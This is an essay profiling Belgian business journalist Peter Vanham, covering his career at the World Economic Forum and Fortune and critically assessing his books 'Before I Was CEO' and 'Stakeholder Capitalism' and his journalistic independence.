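# Peter Vanham: Career, Books and Business Journalism

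## How did Peter Vanham become a business journalist and author?

Peter Vanham (born 1986) is a Belgian business journalist and author who writes about the world economy and the people who run its largest companies. From 2014 he worked at the World Economic Forum (the Forum), a Geneva-based organisation founded by Klaus Schwab that holds the annual Davos meeting of business and political leaders. In 2022 he moved to the American business magazine Fortune, where his latest post was editorial director for leadership, according to Building Bridges' *Peter Vanham*, a speaker note for a 2026 conference. Much of his writing concerns stakeholder capitalism, the view that companies should seek long-term value for everyone they affect, including workers, customers, communities and the environment, not only shareholders. The opposing view, shareholder primacy, is that a company's managers should serve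 its shareholders first. Investors and others use environmental, social and governance (ESG) criteria to judge companies on more than their financial results.

### From gardens to journalism

Most of the available information about Vanham's early career comes from Vanham himself. The fullest account is his LinkedIn profile. LittleSis, a database of links between powerful people, has a copy from about mid-2020. Unless another source is cited, the details below about his studies and first jobs come from that profile.

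Vanham studied commercial engineering at KU Leuven, a Belgian degree that combines economics, mathematics and science and usually leads to jobs in management. From August 2005 to March 2009, while a student, he ran Via Verde, a firm in the town of Lier that designed and maintained gardens for households and small businesses. By its third year the firm employed several other students and subcontracted specialised jobs. Vanham calls himself its CEO, but it was a VOF, a Belgian partnership, so he presumably had at least one partner. When he graduated, he liquidated the business and passed its clients to a competitor.

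In September 2009 he joined the Brussels office of Bain & Company, a management consultancy. He spent his first year on cases for financial and consumer companies, and his second largely on mergers and acquisitions for private equity clients. He left in July 2011 and retrained as a journalist, taking a master's in business and economics journalism at Columbia University. He paid for it with a Fulbright scholarship, a US government grant for international exchange, as also recorded in *Peter Vanham*, a speaker note from ITU, the UN telecommunications agency.

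Vanham probably studied at Columbia in 2011–12, although no dated record of the degree confirms this. *I-House Alumnus Searches for the Big Life Lessons*, published by International House, the New York student residence where he lived, dates his arrival as a Columbia student to autumn 2012, which is probably a year late. On LinkedIn, Vanham leaves the degree undated and places himself in Zurich and Berlin from September to December 2012. The 2011–12 academic year would fill the gap between Bain and his first work for the Financial Times in May 2012. It also matches Vanham's (2020) account in *Een kleine geschiedenis van grote durvers*, where he recalls landing in New York as a journalism student and leaving after more than eight years. His next job, in Geneva, began in November 2019, so he must have arrived in 2011.

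The Zurich job was at Handelszeitung, a Swiss financial weekly then owned by the German publisher Axel Springer. International House calls it an internship, but Vanham gives his title as reporter. His subjects included the investments of Norway's state fund, Swiss companies in Myanmar and Chinese takeovers abroad. He also wrote for beyondbrics, the Financial Times' emerging markets hub. He covered deals, start-ups and sovereign wealth funds there at first, and later wrote an occasional book review or opinion piece.

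He did this work as a freelancer and published widely. His World Economic Forum author page, *Peter Vanham*, lists The Philadelphia Inquirer, the Belgian papers De Tijd and L'Echo, and the Dutch paper Het Financieele Dagblad. *Peter Vanham*, from the Belgian journalism fund Fonds Pascal Decroos, adds Business Insider, and Fortune Global Forum's *Peter Vanham* adds Harvard Business Review, Foreign Policy and Quartz.

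Soon after changing careers, Vanham went back into business for two years. With a grant from the Prince Albert Fund, a Belgian scheme that sends young people to run a project abroad, he set up the American arm of Eddy Merckx Cycles, the bicycle maker founded by the Belgian racing champion. An outside source, BikeRadar's *Eddy Merckx relaunches in the US*, quotes him as US manager and explains the plan. Merckx bicycles were already on sale in America, but supply and support were scarce. The new company would sell its top model online for $5,500 to $12,000, build it in Belgium and ship it to a shop near the buyer, which would also service it. No outside source backs Vanham's claim that he doubled revenues and quadrupled the order book. In December 2014 he joined the Forum as lead writer and head of its US media relations, and he finished his first book there.

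### *Before I Was CEO*

That book began when Handelszeitung assigned Vanham to interview Paul Bulcke, then chief executive of Nestlé. Vanham hoped for an exclusive conversation about the company's successes and failures, but when he arrived, he learned that he could ask only about Bulcke's "student times". They talked for an hour and a half, and Vanham later told International House that it was one of the most insightful conversations he had ever had.

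Belgian connections helped Vanham get some of his interviews. In *3 Effective Leadership Lessons From Successful CEOs* (2016), an article for the Forum, he explains that Bulcke is also Belgian and had belonged to the same student organisation, and that several other interviews came through the network of Belgians abroad. Bulcke also studied the same subject as Vanham, as *Paul Bulcke*, a CV from the drug company Roche, lists a commercial engineering degree from Louvain in 1976.

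The publisher's description gives a grander beginning, in which the young Vanham asked leaders at Davos whether they had always known what they wanted to be, which "watershed moments" had made them who they were, and when they got on track to become a CEO. The two stories are compatible. Vanham wrote in December 2016 that he had spent four years on the interviews, which places their start in Zurich in 2012.

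Wiley published *Before I Was CEO* in November 2016, first in the United States and at the end of the month in Europe and Asia. Vanham's profile and the library catalogue entry both give 2017, perhaps because the publisher put the coming year on a late-autumn title. The book was not published in 2015; his profile gives December 2015 as the date he started as a Wiley author.

The contents page of *Before I Was CEO* lists nineteen leaders, though Vanham usually speaks of twenty. Only three of the nineteen are women. Besides Bulcke, the list includes Jean-François van Boxmeer of Heineken, Susan Cameron of the tobacco company Reynolds American, Kris Gopalakrishnan of the Indian software company Infosys and Rick Goings of Tupperware. Not all were corporate chiefs. Three came from business schools (Wharton, NYU Stern and London Business School), and others ran the American Red Cross and PATH, a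 health charity.

Each chapter of Vanham's *Before I Was CEO* (2016) tells one or more life stories, and all but the last close with lessons. The first chapter, a typical one, opens in Boston in 1990 at Bain, Vanham's former employer. Bain was in serious financial trouble, and many managers and partners were leaving. A colleague asked Orit Gadiesh, a 37-year-old partner, whether he should accept an outside offer. She could hardly blame him, since she was talking to headhunters herself.

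The chapter then goes back to Gadiesh's youth in Israel, where she began her military service at 17 in the office of the army's deputy chief of staff. During one conflict, she listened in the bunker where the generals made their decisions. When a soldier under fire said he needed to do something, generals several ranks above him usually agreed. Gadiesh told Vanham that she learned there to trust her people and to make decisions as a team with imperfect information.

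Gadiesh studied psychology in Jerusalem, meant to become a professor, and won a place on Harvard's joint MBA and doctoral programme though she knew almost no English. Harvard teaches business through written cases, and an early one was about whether Kellogg's should add another cereal to its range. Gadiesh had never eaten cereal or been inside a supermarket, so a friend took her to look at the shelves. Each case took her six hours to read instead of one. At midnight on her third day, with a long case unfinished, she decided that she could not do it and went to bed. The next morning she planned to master the important cases, join a study group, talk to the professors and stop being shy about asking.

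One professor suggested that, with no background in economics, she might as well fail the course. She spent three hours and forty minutes of the exam reading a forty-page case. With no time left for a full answer, she wrote down the analyses she would have done, the two options she would have weighed and the one she would have chosen. The professor marked it "Excellent" because she had thought about options before starting. She finished in the top 5 percent of her class in 1977, gave up the idea of teaching, turned down two department stores and joined Bain, which was then four years old. She was its chairman when Vanham interviewed her.

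The main lesson Vanham took from such stories was that one should not try to become a CEO. In the World Economic Forum's *The trick to becoming CEO?* (2016), he reports Bulcke's reasons: the ambition is arrogant, it puts your happiness in the future, and it suggests you are not concerned with doing your present job well. Chris Burggraeve, once marketing chief of the brewer AB InBev, gave the more practical reason that neither that post nor the company existed when he was young. Patrick De Maeseneire, a former head of the staffing company Adecco, advised against thinking about a career at all before 30 or 35.

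Vanham recommends using those years to gather experience, preferably far from headquarters. Bulcke sold Nestlé products in the slums of Lima, where he learned to call on customers in the morning, before other suppliers had taken the day's cash. Van Boxmeer spent his first decade with Heineken in Africa. *3 lessons from brewing Heineken in Africa* (Vanham, 2015), a preview of the book, describes how Van Boxmeer handled hyperinflation in Congo. He took payment when the beer arrived, at that day's price, so he carried the exchange risk but not the risk that a customer would never pay.

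Vanham's other main conclusion is that personal happiness matters more to get right than work, which he infers from the fact that nearly all the leaders had a stable relationship, often from their early twenties. He also advises readers to network through groups they already belong to, such as a university or a circle of compatriots, rather than at cocktail parties. He was still giving talks on the book two years later. *Author Peter Vanham Shares Life Lessons from CEOs* (Becker, 2018) quotes him telling MBA students in Wisconsin that a career is "a marathon of experiences".

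### Can the interviews show what makes a CEO?

In the book's closing chapter, *Conclusions*, Vanham claims that there is a "recipe for success" that readers can copy. I think the interviews cannot support this because everyone in the book succeeded.

Suppose 90 percent of CEOs have long, happy marriages. If the same is true of 90 percent of the colleagues who started beside them and stalled in middle management, marriage does not help explain who reached the top. Vanham did not interview those colleagues. He writes that the family pattern "indicated correlation", but a correlation requires variation in both variables, and everyone in his sample reached the top. Gadiesh's chapter mentions someone who could provide a comparison, a man with an outside offer. To judge whether staying at Bain in 1990 was wise, one would want to know what happened to him and to everyone else who left or stayed.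 One would also want to know how many struggling students handed in a half-finished exam to a less generous professor.

Another problem with the years abroad is that companies may send their most promising recruits to run distant markets, which would make the posting a sign of promise rather than its cause. By Vanham's account, Heineken already regarded van Boxmeer as a high-potential manager during his time in Congo. The advice on networks is partly circular, since Vanham found several of his subjects through the kind of network he recommends. On ambition, he concedes that people at the top can easily play down what it took to get there. He says he dug deeper and found no ruthlessness, but he did so by interviewing the same people.

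Vanham's examples do support one part of his argument, that the leaders did not need a wealthy family, an MBA from Harvard or Stanford, or the ambition to be CEO. One counterexample is enough to show that something is unnecessary, and he has plenty. These things may still improve the odds, though, and Gadiesh had a Harvard MBA.

Elena Botelho of the consultancy ghSMART discussed a larger, ten-year study of CEOs in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine. She and her colleagues found that successful CEOs decide quickly, are very reliable, manage relationships well and adapt fast. The last two traits overlap with Vanham's lessons on networks and failure, but none of the four concerns a settled home life or a decade abroad.

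*Before I Was CEO* seems to have drawn little press attention. On Goodreads it has 65 ratings, averaging about 3.7 out of 5, and five written reviews. Two are warm. One reader enjoyed the stories but found Vanham's analysis unconvincing, and another raised the hindsight objection, asking whether the patterns "weren't just coincidences". The praise on the jacket consists of endorsements rather than reviews, and some of it came from Vanham's professional circle. James Kynge, who commended the book's "genuinely valuable insights", was emerging markets editor at the Financial Times, for which Vanham wrote about emerging markets.

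### *Grote durvers*

Vanham's next book was about historical figures rather than living executives. The Belgian publisher Lannoo published *Een kleine geschiedenis van grote durvers* (roughly, "A Small History of Great Darers") in 2020, though his profile that year still listed it under the working title "Brave Belgians". In the introduction, Vanham says the idea came from homesickness in New York and irritation with the history he had learned at school, which mostly showed Belgians as anonymous serfs and burghers pushed around by foreign powers. He wanted to show that the region had produced as many entrepreneurs and adventurers as its neighbours. He doesn't present the book as scholarship; he took the facts from existing reference works and intended it for bedside reading rather than university use.

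Its eleven chapters run from the seventh century to the twentieth. Their subjects include the crusader Godfrey of Bouillon, the Leuven printer Dirk Martens, the Jesuit Ferdinand Verbiest in China, the industrialist Ernest Solvay, and Isabelle Gatti de Gamond, who pioneered schooling for girls. Vanham treats them all as a business journalist would. In the first chapter, the missionaries who founded the abbeys of Ghent and Saint-Omer are running "start-ups" with a three-step plan: strike a deal with the local king or noble for land, convert the people living on it, then build an abbey in the middle and set the converts to draining marshes. He remarks that one founding family, several of whom later became saints, seemed mainly concerned with securing its property. But he again selects winners, the abbeys that grew into towns.

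The final chapter pairs Paul Janssen, the namesake of a drug company, with the much less famous Arthur Leroi, a glass merchant. Leroi was the brother-in-law of Vanham's grandfather. Vanham had recorded his grandfather's stories about Leroi on visits home and played them back in New York.

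## What did he do at the World Economic Forum, and what does "Stakeholder Capitalism" argue?

Vanham spent more than seven years at the Forum, doing both press work and writing. The dates and duties here come from his LinkedIn profile, as copied by LittleSis in 2020. He was US media lead from December 2014 to November 2019. Based in New York, he dealt with American journalists and planned publicity for the Forum's work on finance, investors, transport and Technology Pioneers, its annual selection of start-ups. As lead writer, he also wrote articles and op-eds on globalisation and leadership, and helped define the Forum's official position on both. While working there, he took the Forum's two-year management programme, in which business schools such as Wharton and INSEAD teach the modules and the Forum awards the master's degree.

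In November 2019 he became head of chairman's communications and of the International Media Council, and was now based in Geneva. In the first role he helped Schwab with all his public statements. HiCue Speakers, an agency that offers Vanham as a speaker, lists op-eds in Time, Foreign Affairs, Project Syndicate and more than thirty other outlets, along with interviews in papers including the New York Times and Le Figaro. These were presumably Schwab's, though the agency's wording could also refer to Vanham.

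The International Media Council is the Forum's group of editors-in-chief and other media leaders. Vanham convened its members to discuss their industry and to talk with people such as António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, and Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. The members came from papers like the Financial Times and the Wall Street Journal, which also interviewed Schwab, the Forum's chairman. So Vanham was promoting Schwab to the press while hosting the editors who decided how to cover him.

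Vanham left the World Economic Forum for Fortune in 2022. The Forum's author page lists him as its former deputy head of media. His 2020 profile doesn't include that title, so he may have received it later.

The clearest example of his own writing from these years is a series on globalisation that he produced before the Davos meeting of January 2019. The last piece, *A brief history of globalization* (2019), opens with the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba choosing Xi'an, once a terminus of the Silk Road, for a regional headquarters. Vanham then follows trade from the Silk Road through the spice routes and the age of European exploration to the industrial boom that ended in 1914, and then through the waves of globalisation after 1945 and after the fall of the Soviet Union. He finishes with "Globalization 4.0", that year's Davos theme. According to Business Standard (2019), the Forum used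 the term to mean that new technology was arriving together with geopolitical shifts, inequality and climate change, and that existing institutions could not cope.

### Who wrote *Stakeholder Capitalism*?

Wiley published "Stakeholder Capitalism" in January 2021. The title page credits "Klaus Schwab with Peter Vanham", and the copyright belongs to the Forum. In its press release, the World Economic Forum (2021) called Vanham the co-author, attributed every idea and quotation to Schwab, and told journalists to ask Vanham for review copies.

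The preface to *Stakeholder Capitalism* is in Schwab's voice and signed only by him. He recalls discussing the book in Geneva in early February 2020 with a colleague, whom he does not name, when the head of the Forum's Beijing office rang to report a lockdown. He stopped work on the book while the Forum dealt with the pandemic, and returned to it convinced that the analysis still held. He also writes that the views are his own and coloured by his life, and much of the first chapter is memoir. Schwab grew up in Ravensburg, in southern Germany, and remembers watching from his parents' roof as bombs set fire to Friedrichshafen, 18 kilometres away.

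Vanham probably did much of the reporting and wrote a good deal of the prose, but nobody has published an account of who did what. HiCue Speakers credits the book with original reporting from Singapore, Denmark, Indonesia and China and interviews with dozens of economists and business leaders. Vanham's job description at the time included writing the Forum's "thought leadership on the world economy". The globalisation chapter also has a heading about "early beginnings and spice routes", which suggests that it reworks his 2019 history. *What is stakeholder capitalism?*, an article Schwab and Vanham adapted from part of the book, opens by referring to "our book", but the "I" in the next paragraph is Schwab, who was writing about stakeholders in 1971, fifteen years before Vanham was born.

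HiCue Speakers goes further and says that Vanham developed the book's new stakeholder model, but the agency's statement is the only basis for that claim. The diagrams of the model credit both Schwab and Vanham, and they update a 1971 diagram credited to Schwab alone.

The agency also links Vanham to *The Great Reset*, which he did not write. Schwab wrote *COVID-19: The Great Reset* (2020) with the economist Thierry Malleret, as confirmed by the notes on the authors in *Stakeholder Capitalism*. An old title may have added to the confusion. The Australian bookshop Abbey's listed *Stakeholder Capitalism* as "The Global Reset: The Case for Stakeholder Capitalism", with the same ISBN.

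### What went wrong after the war

In *Capitalismo Stakeholder* (2022), the Brazilian edition, Schwab and Vanham start their argument with the three decades after 1945. They describe Western economies that grew by 5 to 7 percent a year while wages rose and welfare states expanded. In their account, owners and workers both believed they had created this prosperity together and should share it. German law gave the idea some force from 1952, when employees at most companies began choosing a third of the supervisory board, which oversees managers.

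In 1973, participants at Davos endorsed a manifesto along the same lines. It committed managers to serve customers, investors, employees and society, and to harmonise their interests. Investors were to receive a higher return than government bonds paid. Profit was a means rather than the purpose, necessary because a company could not survive to serve anyone without it.

The rival view that prevailed came from the Chicago economist Milton Friedman, who argued in 1970 that the social responsibility of business was to increase its profits. Schwab and Vanham argue that this view, together with deregulation and weaker unions, led to growth from the 1980s onward that benefited fewer people and did more harm to the environment. They call the result shareholder capitalism, an economy based on shareholder primacy.

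They also blame bad measurement, citing Simon Kuznets, the economist who helped create national income statistics in the 1930s. Kuznets warned that GDP was a crude guide for policy, but governments made it their main goal. The Kuznets curve shows inequality falling once an economy has developed far enough, but he cautioned that he had based it on fragile data from a short and possibly unusual period. Other economists later drew a similar curve for pollution, which he never endorsed. Schwab and Vanham think both curves encouraged governments to wait for growth to cure problems that it was making worse.

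In *After the rise of the West and Asia*, a companion article to the book, Vanham and Harris (2021) call China's system state capitalism, in which most of the economy is in private hands but the government sets the direction and steps in at critical moments. They credit this system with the greatest economic development in history, but they also find that China ended up with the same two problems as the West, rising inequality and rising emissions.

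"Stakeholder Capitalism" uses the "elephant graph" of the economists Branko Milanovic and Christoph Lakner to show who gained. The graph ranks the world's people by income from left to right and plots how much each group's income grew over about four decades. The line is high for many of the world's poor, who became the new middle classes of China and other emerging economies. It dips for a group that includes much of the Western working class, then rises steeply for the richest one percent, so it looks like an elephant with a raised trunk.

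Vanham's diagnosis is that each system puts one party's interest first, the shareholder's in the West and the state's in China, but the evidence for this is thin. If shareholder primacy caused inequality in America, something else must have caused it in China. Emissions rose wherever countries industrialised, including in Germany, where workers sat on the boards of companies that burned coal. Schwab and Vanham themselves describe how the oil price quadrupled in 1973 and doubled in 1979, so it is hard to separate the influence of Friedman's essay from the end of cheap energy.

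### Trade, jobs and automation

Schwab and Vanham do not treat trade or technology as harmful in itself. They argue that trade and technology raised wages in the early post-war decades but did more for owners than for workers later, when companies had grown larger and unions weaker. Two firms from Schwab's home region illustrate the different effects of trade. ZF, a car-parts maker in Friedrichshafen, formed its first joint venture in China in 1993 and had more than twenty production sites there by 2006. Ravensburger, the puzzle company in Schwab's home town, met global competition by asking its employees for concessions.

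Vanham and Harris attribute part of the shared growth after 1945 to "labour-augmenting" technology, machines that make workers more productive instead of replacing them. They don't claim that technology will always be of this kind. How a country can respond depends on its institutions, and they point to Denmark, the Netherlands and Germany, where companies, unions and governments still negotiate together. The Forum made the same case in a podcast series that shared the book's title. The episode *An economy that works for workers* (2021) featured the chief economist of the Danish metalworkers' union and examined why unions were declining even though they protected jobs and pay.

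The opening chapter of "Stakeholder Capitalism" mentions AI in one sentence, which says that machine learning, now labelled "artificial intelligence", revived after the dot-com crash. The later chapter on technology starts with changes in the labour market and in business, then places them in a sequence of four industrial revolutions. "Fourth Industrial Revolution" is Schwab's term for the current wave of digital technology. Wiley published the book almost two years before ChatGPT appeared, and it is best read as an argument about who bargains over new machines rather than a forecast of what they would do.

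### The stakeholder model

Schwab's 1971 diagram had the company in the middle, surrounded by its stakeholders. The 2021 version has people and the planet in the middle, surrounded by four groups, each with its own goal. Companies seek profits in the short run and value in the long run. Governments seek prosperity for as many people as possible. Civil society, from unions to universities, gives its members a purpose, and international bodies such as the UN try to keep the peace. Each group may still pursue its goal, as long as the well-being of people and the planet comes first.

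The change greatly widens Schwab's theory, which in 1971 was about how managers should run a firm. Fifty years later he and Vanham were describing how to run the world economy, and a company that follows their advice can fail if governments do not do their part. The model also has no rule for resolving conflicts. Closing a coal mine helps the planet but hurts the miners, and a manager cannot work out how quickly to close it from a diagram with both at its centre.

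Schwab and Vanham recount such a conflict at Ravensburger in their first chapter. In 1997 the management proposed a pact to safeguard the company's production sites, offering job security in return for concessions from employees to keep the company competitive. Most employees accepted, but their union objected that the pact breached the industry-wide collective agreement and that a company doing well did not need it. Relations deteriorated. The union had been weak at Ravensburger, as it often was in family firms, but the dispute strengthened it, and the managers afterwards dealt more constructively with the works council, the employees' elected body.

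Ravensburger reached a better balance between its stakeholders, but only after one group had gained enough power to insist on it. German law had exempted family-controlled firms from the rule on worker directors because their community ties were supposed to make conflict rare. Those ties did not prevent a serious quarrel at Ravensburger, and bargaining power did more than shared values to settle it.

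The last part of *Stakeholder Capitalism* turns to larger models. Among companies, Schwab gives the most prominent place to Maersk, the Danish shipping group. Its chairman at the time, Jim Hagemann Snabe, gave the optimistic version of the theory in an endorsement for Samans and Nelson's *Sustainable Enterprise Value Creation*, saying that technology now lets a company serve all its stakeholders at once, so nobody has to lose. In 2018 Maersk pledged to bring its net carbon emissions to zero by 2050, a hard promise for a business whose ships run on oil. But Maersk is not a typical company, because a foundation created by its founder controls most of the votes. This makes it much easier for its managers to plan for 2050 than it would be at a firm whose investors might soon sell their shares.

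Singapore serves as the example of stakeholder government. Its results make it a good example, since about four in five residents live in flats that the state built, and most of them are owners. The way it is governed fits the model less well. Vanham and Harris want civil society to be an equal partner of government and business, but one party has governed Singapore since 1959, and the law restricts strikes and protests.

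Schwab and Vanham end with their answer to Kuznets, New Zealand's Living Standards Framework, a set of indicators the Treasury uses to track things like health, housing and the environment alongside income. In 2019 the government used it to prepare a "wellbeing budget" that prioritized mental health and child poverty. This is the most practical of the proposals, because another finance ministry could copy it without changes to its country's constitution or company law. Ministers would still have to decide how much income to give up for other goals, such as cleaner rivers.

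### Reviews and objections

The Forum gathered many endorsements for the book, including from the chief executives of Microsoft and Bank of America, the prime ministers of Belgium and the Netherlands, and the head of Oxfam. These endorsements are weak evidence of the book's quality. Marc Benioff of Salesforce and the cellist Yo-Yo Ma, who both praised it, sat on the Forum's board of trustees, and the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, called Schwab "my good friend".

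Independent reviews of *Stakeholder Capitalism* were fewer and more mixed. Kaaba, reviewing it for the journal Digital Policy Studies in 2022, found the case for an alternative to shareholder capitalism compelling. getAbstract, which sells book summaries, rated the book 8 out of 10 and called it visionary, but had reservations about how its support for unions and diversity would be received. Irish Tech News was the most sceptical. Its reviewer was willing to be persuaded, but asked whether multinationals that had paid for climate denial campaigns were the right people to repair the damage.

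*The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020), by Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School, makes a more technical objection to the whole doctrine. In its popular form, the objection is that managers accountable to everyone are accountable to no one. Shareholders can vote directors out, but customers, neighbours and, in most countries, employees cannot. If managers may justify a decision by its benefit to any of these groups, they can justify almost any decision, including one that mainly suits themselves. Because executives' pay and job security still depend on shareholders, Bebchuk and Tallarita expect the other groups to gain very little.

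Bebchuk and Tallarita tested this on the Business Roundtable, an association of American chief executives that declared its commitment to all stakeholders in 2019. The Forum's press release for the book cites that declaration as a sign that Schwab's views were becoming mainstream. Bebchuk and Tallarita asked the companies which decision-maker had approved signing it. Of the 48 that replied, only one had put the decision to its board. A chief executive who meant to change the company's purpose would normally need the board's consent, so most of the signatories probably expected to carry on as before.

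Schwab's answer is to measure what companies do. In 2020 the Forum published its Stakeholder Capitalism Metrics, a common list of things for companies to disclose, including greenhouse gas emissions, pay gaps and taxes paid. More than 60 of its members had signed up by the time the book came out. Disclosure helps outsiders catch a company that breaks its promises, but it does not give them the power to punish it, and it leaves managers to decide how much pollution a given number of jobs is worth. Schwab and Vanham's first chapter contains a better answer, which is that German workers have some power over managers because they elect a third of the supervisory board. That power has to come from legislation rather than from a company's pledge at Davos.

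Schwab also replies that companies will look after their stakeholders because it pays. He told the Swiss business school IMD (2021) that consumers increasingly prefer responsible firms and that talented people want to work for them. This is often true, but it concedes a lot to Friedman, because a manager who cares only about shareholders will also treat workers well where doing so raises profits. The two doctrines differ only where treating workers well permanently lowers profits, and in those cases self-interest gives companies no reason to do it.

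The other common complaint is that the doctrine mostly serves corporate image, and Schwab has come to accept part of it. Schwab (2025), in *What stakeholder capitalism is and what it isn't*, admits that some companies used the idea as a marketing tool and that their greenwashing (false or inflated environmental claims) reduced public trust in it. He adds that ESG reporting, which was meant to fix this, became so complicated that it sometimes led to superficial compliance. He still recommends simpler measures that are accepted worldwide. He blames companies that chase short-term gains and considers the principle itself sound. His defence would be more convincing if he said what result would count against the principle, because any company that endorses it and then misbehaves can be dismissed as insincere.

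Two months later, in April 2025, Schwab resigned as chairman of the Forum's trustees, who had opened an inquiry into a whistleblower's allegations about his conduct. He denied the allegations. In August the trustees announced that the investigators had found no evidence of material wrongdoing by Schwab, only minor irregularities. *Stakeholder Capitalism* lost some of the authority it had gained from its first author's position, though the affair has no bearing on whether the book's argument is right.

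## What did he lead at Fortune, and what came next?

Fortune hired Vanham in August 2022 as executive editor of Fortune Connect, its membership and learning community for executives. The job covered Connect's education, content and editorial programme, not the magazine as a whole. *Fortune hires Vanham as executive editor for Fortune Connect* (Roush, 2022) reported the appointment on the trade site Talking Biz News. Much of it seems to come from Vanham's Forum biography, since it calls the Forum's website "our Agenda website".

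He was soon writing as well. His Fortune author page lists about 225 articles, most of them newsletters, and the earliest is from 9 September 2022.

Vanham signed as "Executive Editor, Fortune Impact and Connect" in December 2022 and as "Executive Editor, Fortune" on 18 January 2024. He later became editorial director for leadership, probably in the spring of 2024. In March 2024 Fortune appointed another executive editor, Alex Wood Morton, to lead its European expansion, and by June Vanham was writing a series for the Leadership section. The exact date can't be determined from his bylines, because Fortune's website puts an author's current title on old articles too. He worked from Geneva.

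### Newsletters, interviews and events

CEO Daily, Fortune's main newsletter for business leaders, comes out every weekday. Alan Murray, then Fortune's chief executive, was its lead writer when Vanham arrived, and Vanham wrote roughly one issue a week that autumn. He shared the byline with Murray and David Meyer at first, and later with Claire Zillman, Nicholas Gordon or Joey Abrams. Those who shared a byline did not always write the opening column together. In May 2024, for example, Vanham signed the column alone and Gordon put together the news items below it.

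The Impact Report, a weekly newsletter on ESG and stakeholder capitalism, was more his own. It replaced Green, Inc., which Eamon Barrett had started in 2019 as The Loop. In the farewell issue of Green, Inc., *Corporate leaders need guidance and accountability on implementing ESG standards*, Barrett (2023) wrote that Vanham had said the new newsletter would show how companies were putting stakeholder capitalism into practice and give readers templates to follow. The first issue in Fortune's *Impact Report* archive is from 3 December 2022, and the newsletter moved to Thursdays the next month. Vanham's last issue appeared on 28 March 2024, and Diane Brady wrote the final one a week later.

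Vanham also headed the Impact Initiative, a membership community for executives responsible for ESG. In December 2022, he reported in CEO Daily on its first gathering, where the main lesson was that "Scope 3" had become the new "net zero" for sustainability chiefs (Vanham and Murray, 2022). Scope 3 emissions are those a company causes indirectly, through its suppliers and the customers who use its products. For 2023, members could expect a two-day meeting in Atlanta, three virtual calls, and a directory of their peers.

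His third newsletter, *CEO Weekly Europe*, covered the companies and executives shaping business in Europe. Its oldest issue in Fortune's archive, written with Gordon, is from 28 November 2023 and features a physicist who had sold his first start-up to Novartis for $3.9 billion and was now promoting a new kind of nuclear energy. For most of that winter, Vanham produced three newsletters a week: *CEO Weekly Europe* on Tuesday, *CEO Daily* on Wednesday and the *Impact Report* on Thursday.

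*Fortune is expanding in Europe* (Morton and Mehta, 2024) introduced Morton to readers in March as "standing in for Peter". On 16 April the same two editors closed the newsletter with *A farewell to CEO Weekly Europe, but stay tuned for more*, and promised a new European one later in the year. Vanham had lost both of his weekly newsletters within a fortnight, leaving him only CEO Daily.

That summer he returned to the subject of his first book. Every Thursday from 13 June to 29 August 2024, Fortune published one of his interviews with chief executives about their careers, work and routines. Jesper Brodin of IKEA talked about setting limits on a job that never ends. Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's state investment fund, described a daily dip in the sea and a sauna before work. Alejandro Reynal of Four Seasons explained how he kept his inbox empty. All twelve interviewees were men, an even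 narrower selection than in *Before I Was CEO*.

Vanham also co-chaired the Fortune Global Forum, the magazine's conference for the heads of large international companies.

### How he built a column

The Impact Report that Fortune (2022) published on 17 December is a good example of Vanham's method. He began by contrasting the Texas lawmakers who grilled executives of the investment firms BlackRock and State Street about ESG that week with the people who did ESG work inside companies, most of whom were typing data into spreadsheets. He asked whether ESG could be more than compliance and accounting, and argued that in 2022 companies had begun to make it part of their strategy.

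His first source was Kristen Sullivan, who led sustainability and ESG services at the consultancy Deloitte. She told him companies increasingly saw ESG reporting as a tool and not the goal. Vanham told readers he is always wary when a services company describes a trend "they happen to have a solution for".

Vanham added an example from a retreat he had attended in Italy in November for the shareholders and managers of Sibelco, a multinational mining company. Its leaders told him that they had moved on from ESG reporting to a "materiality assessment", a survey to find out which issues matter most to a company's stakeholders and its profits. Carbon dioxide emissions came first. Sibelco then looked at ways to capture carbon, and in the week of the column it announced an investment in Eion, a carbon removal company in New Jersey. Vanham concluded that Sibelco could turn a risk into a commercial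 opportunity.

The column explains clearly how a survey can lead to an investment, and the warning about Deloitte is useful. But Sibelco's managers also had an interest in presenting their strategy well, and one mining company's stake in a start-up is little evidence of a change across business, or even at Sibelco, which could make the investment and carry on mining as before. Vanham also doesn't say in what role he attended the retreat or who paid for the trip.

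The same newsletter had better evidence among its news items. WTW had found that 69 percent of S&P 500 companies used at least one ESG measure in their executives' incentive plans, up from 60 percent a year earlier. In Europe the figure was 90 percent. WTW is another consulting firm, and a bonus target is not the same as a strategy, but these numbers cover hundreds of companies and compare two years, both of which are needed to support a claim about what changed in 2022.

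### Was he independent?

Vanham had spent years presenting Schwab's views to the press, and at Fortune he covered Schwab and the Forum as a journalist. He disclosed the connection in at least three articles. His newsletter from Davos in Fortune (2024) ends with a note that he used to work at the Forum. Vanham (2025) repeated this in *The Insider's Guide to Davos* and added that Fortune was hosting its own invitation-only events there. The guide mostly gives practical advice, such as walking because the only main street is always jammed. Semafor (2025) quoted its list of things to avoid (skiing, getting drunk and taking a car) and identified Vanham as "a former WEF staffer".

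He criticised his old employer, the World Economic Forum. In January 2023 he pointed out in CEO Daily that the Forum warned of ESG risks but hardly mentioned ESG in its Davos programme, a contrast made in the full headline of Vanham, Zillman and Murray (2023), *World Economic Forum flags ESG risks*. In the 2024 newsletter he complained that AI and war had pushed climate, nature and health off the main stage. By his count, the number of chief sustainability officers with a white badge, reserved for a company's top participant, had fallen from more than 60 to about 50 in a year. He also noted that participants who chose greener transport had to walk along slushy pavements or take minibuses, which had no priority over private cars.

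He criticised Davos as someone who believed in it. He wanted it to return to its original purpose, and he credited it with the launch of two vaccine organisations, GAVI and CEPI. He also took part that week, moderating a breakfast for sustainability chiefs hosted by the ports company DP World and then reporting what they had said. He mentioned the breakfast openly but did not say whether DP World had paid him or Fortune for it.

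The weakest disclosure came when Schwab announced in May 2024 that he would step down as executive chairman. *The stakeholder capitalism movement is poised to lose two of its champions* (Vanham and Gordon, 2024) discussed what this and the expected retirement of JPMorgan's Jamie Dimon meant for the doctrine. Vanham told readers that he had worked in Schwab's office for three years, but not that he and Schwab had written a book called "Stakeholder Capitalism". The book was more relevant than the job, because an author has a reputation to protect when he judges whether his own book's idea has a future.

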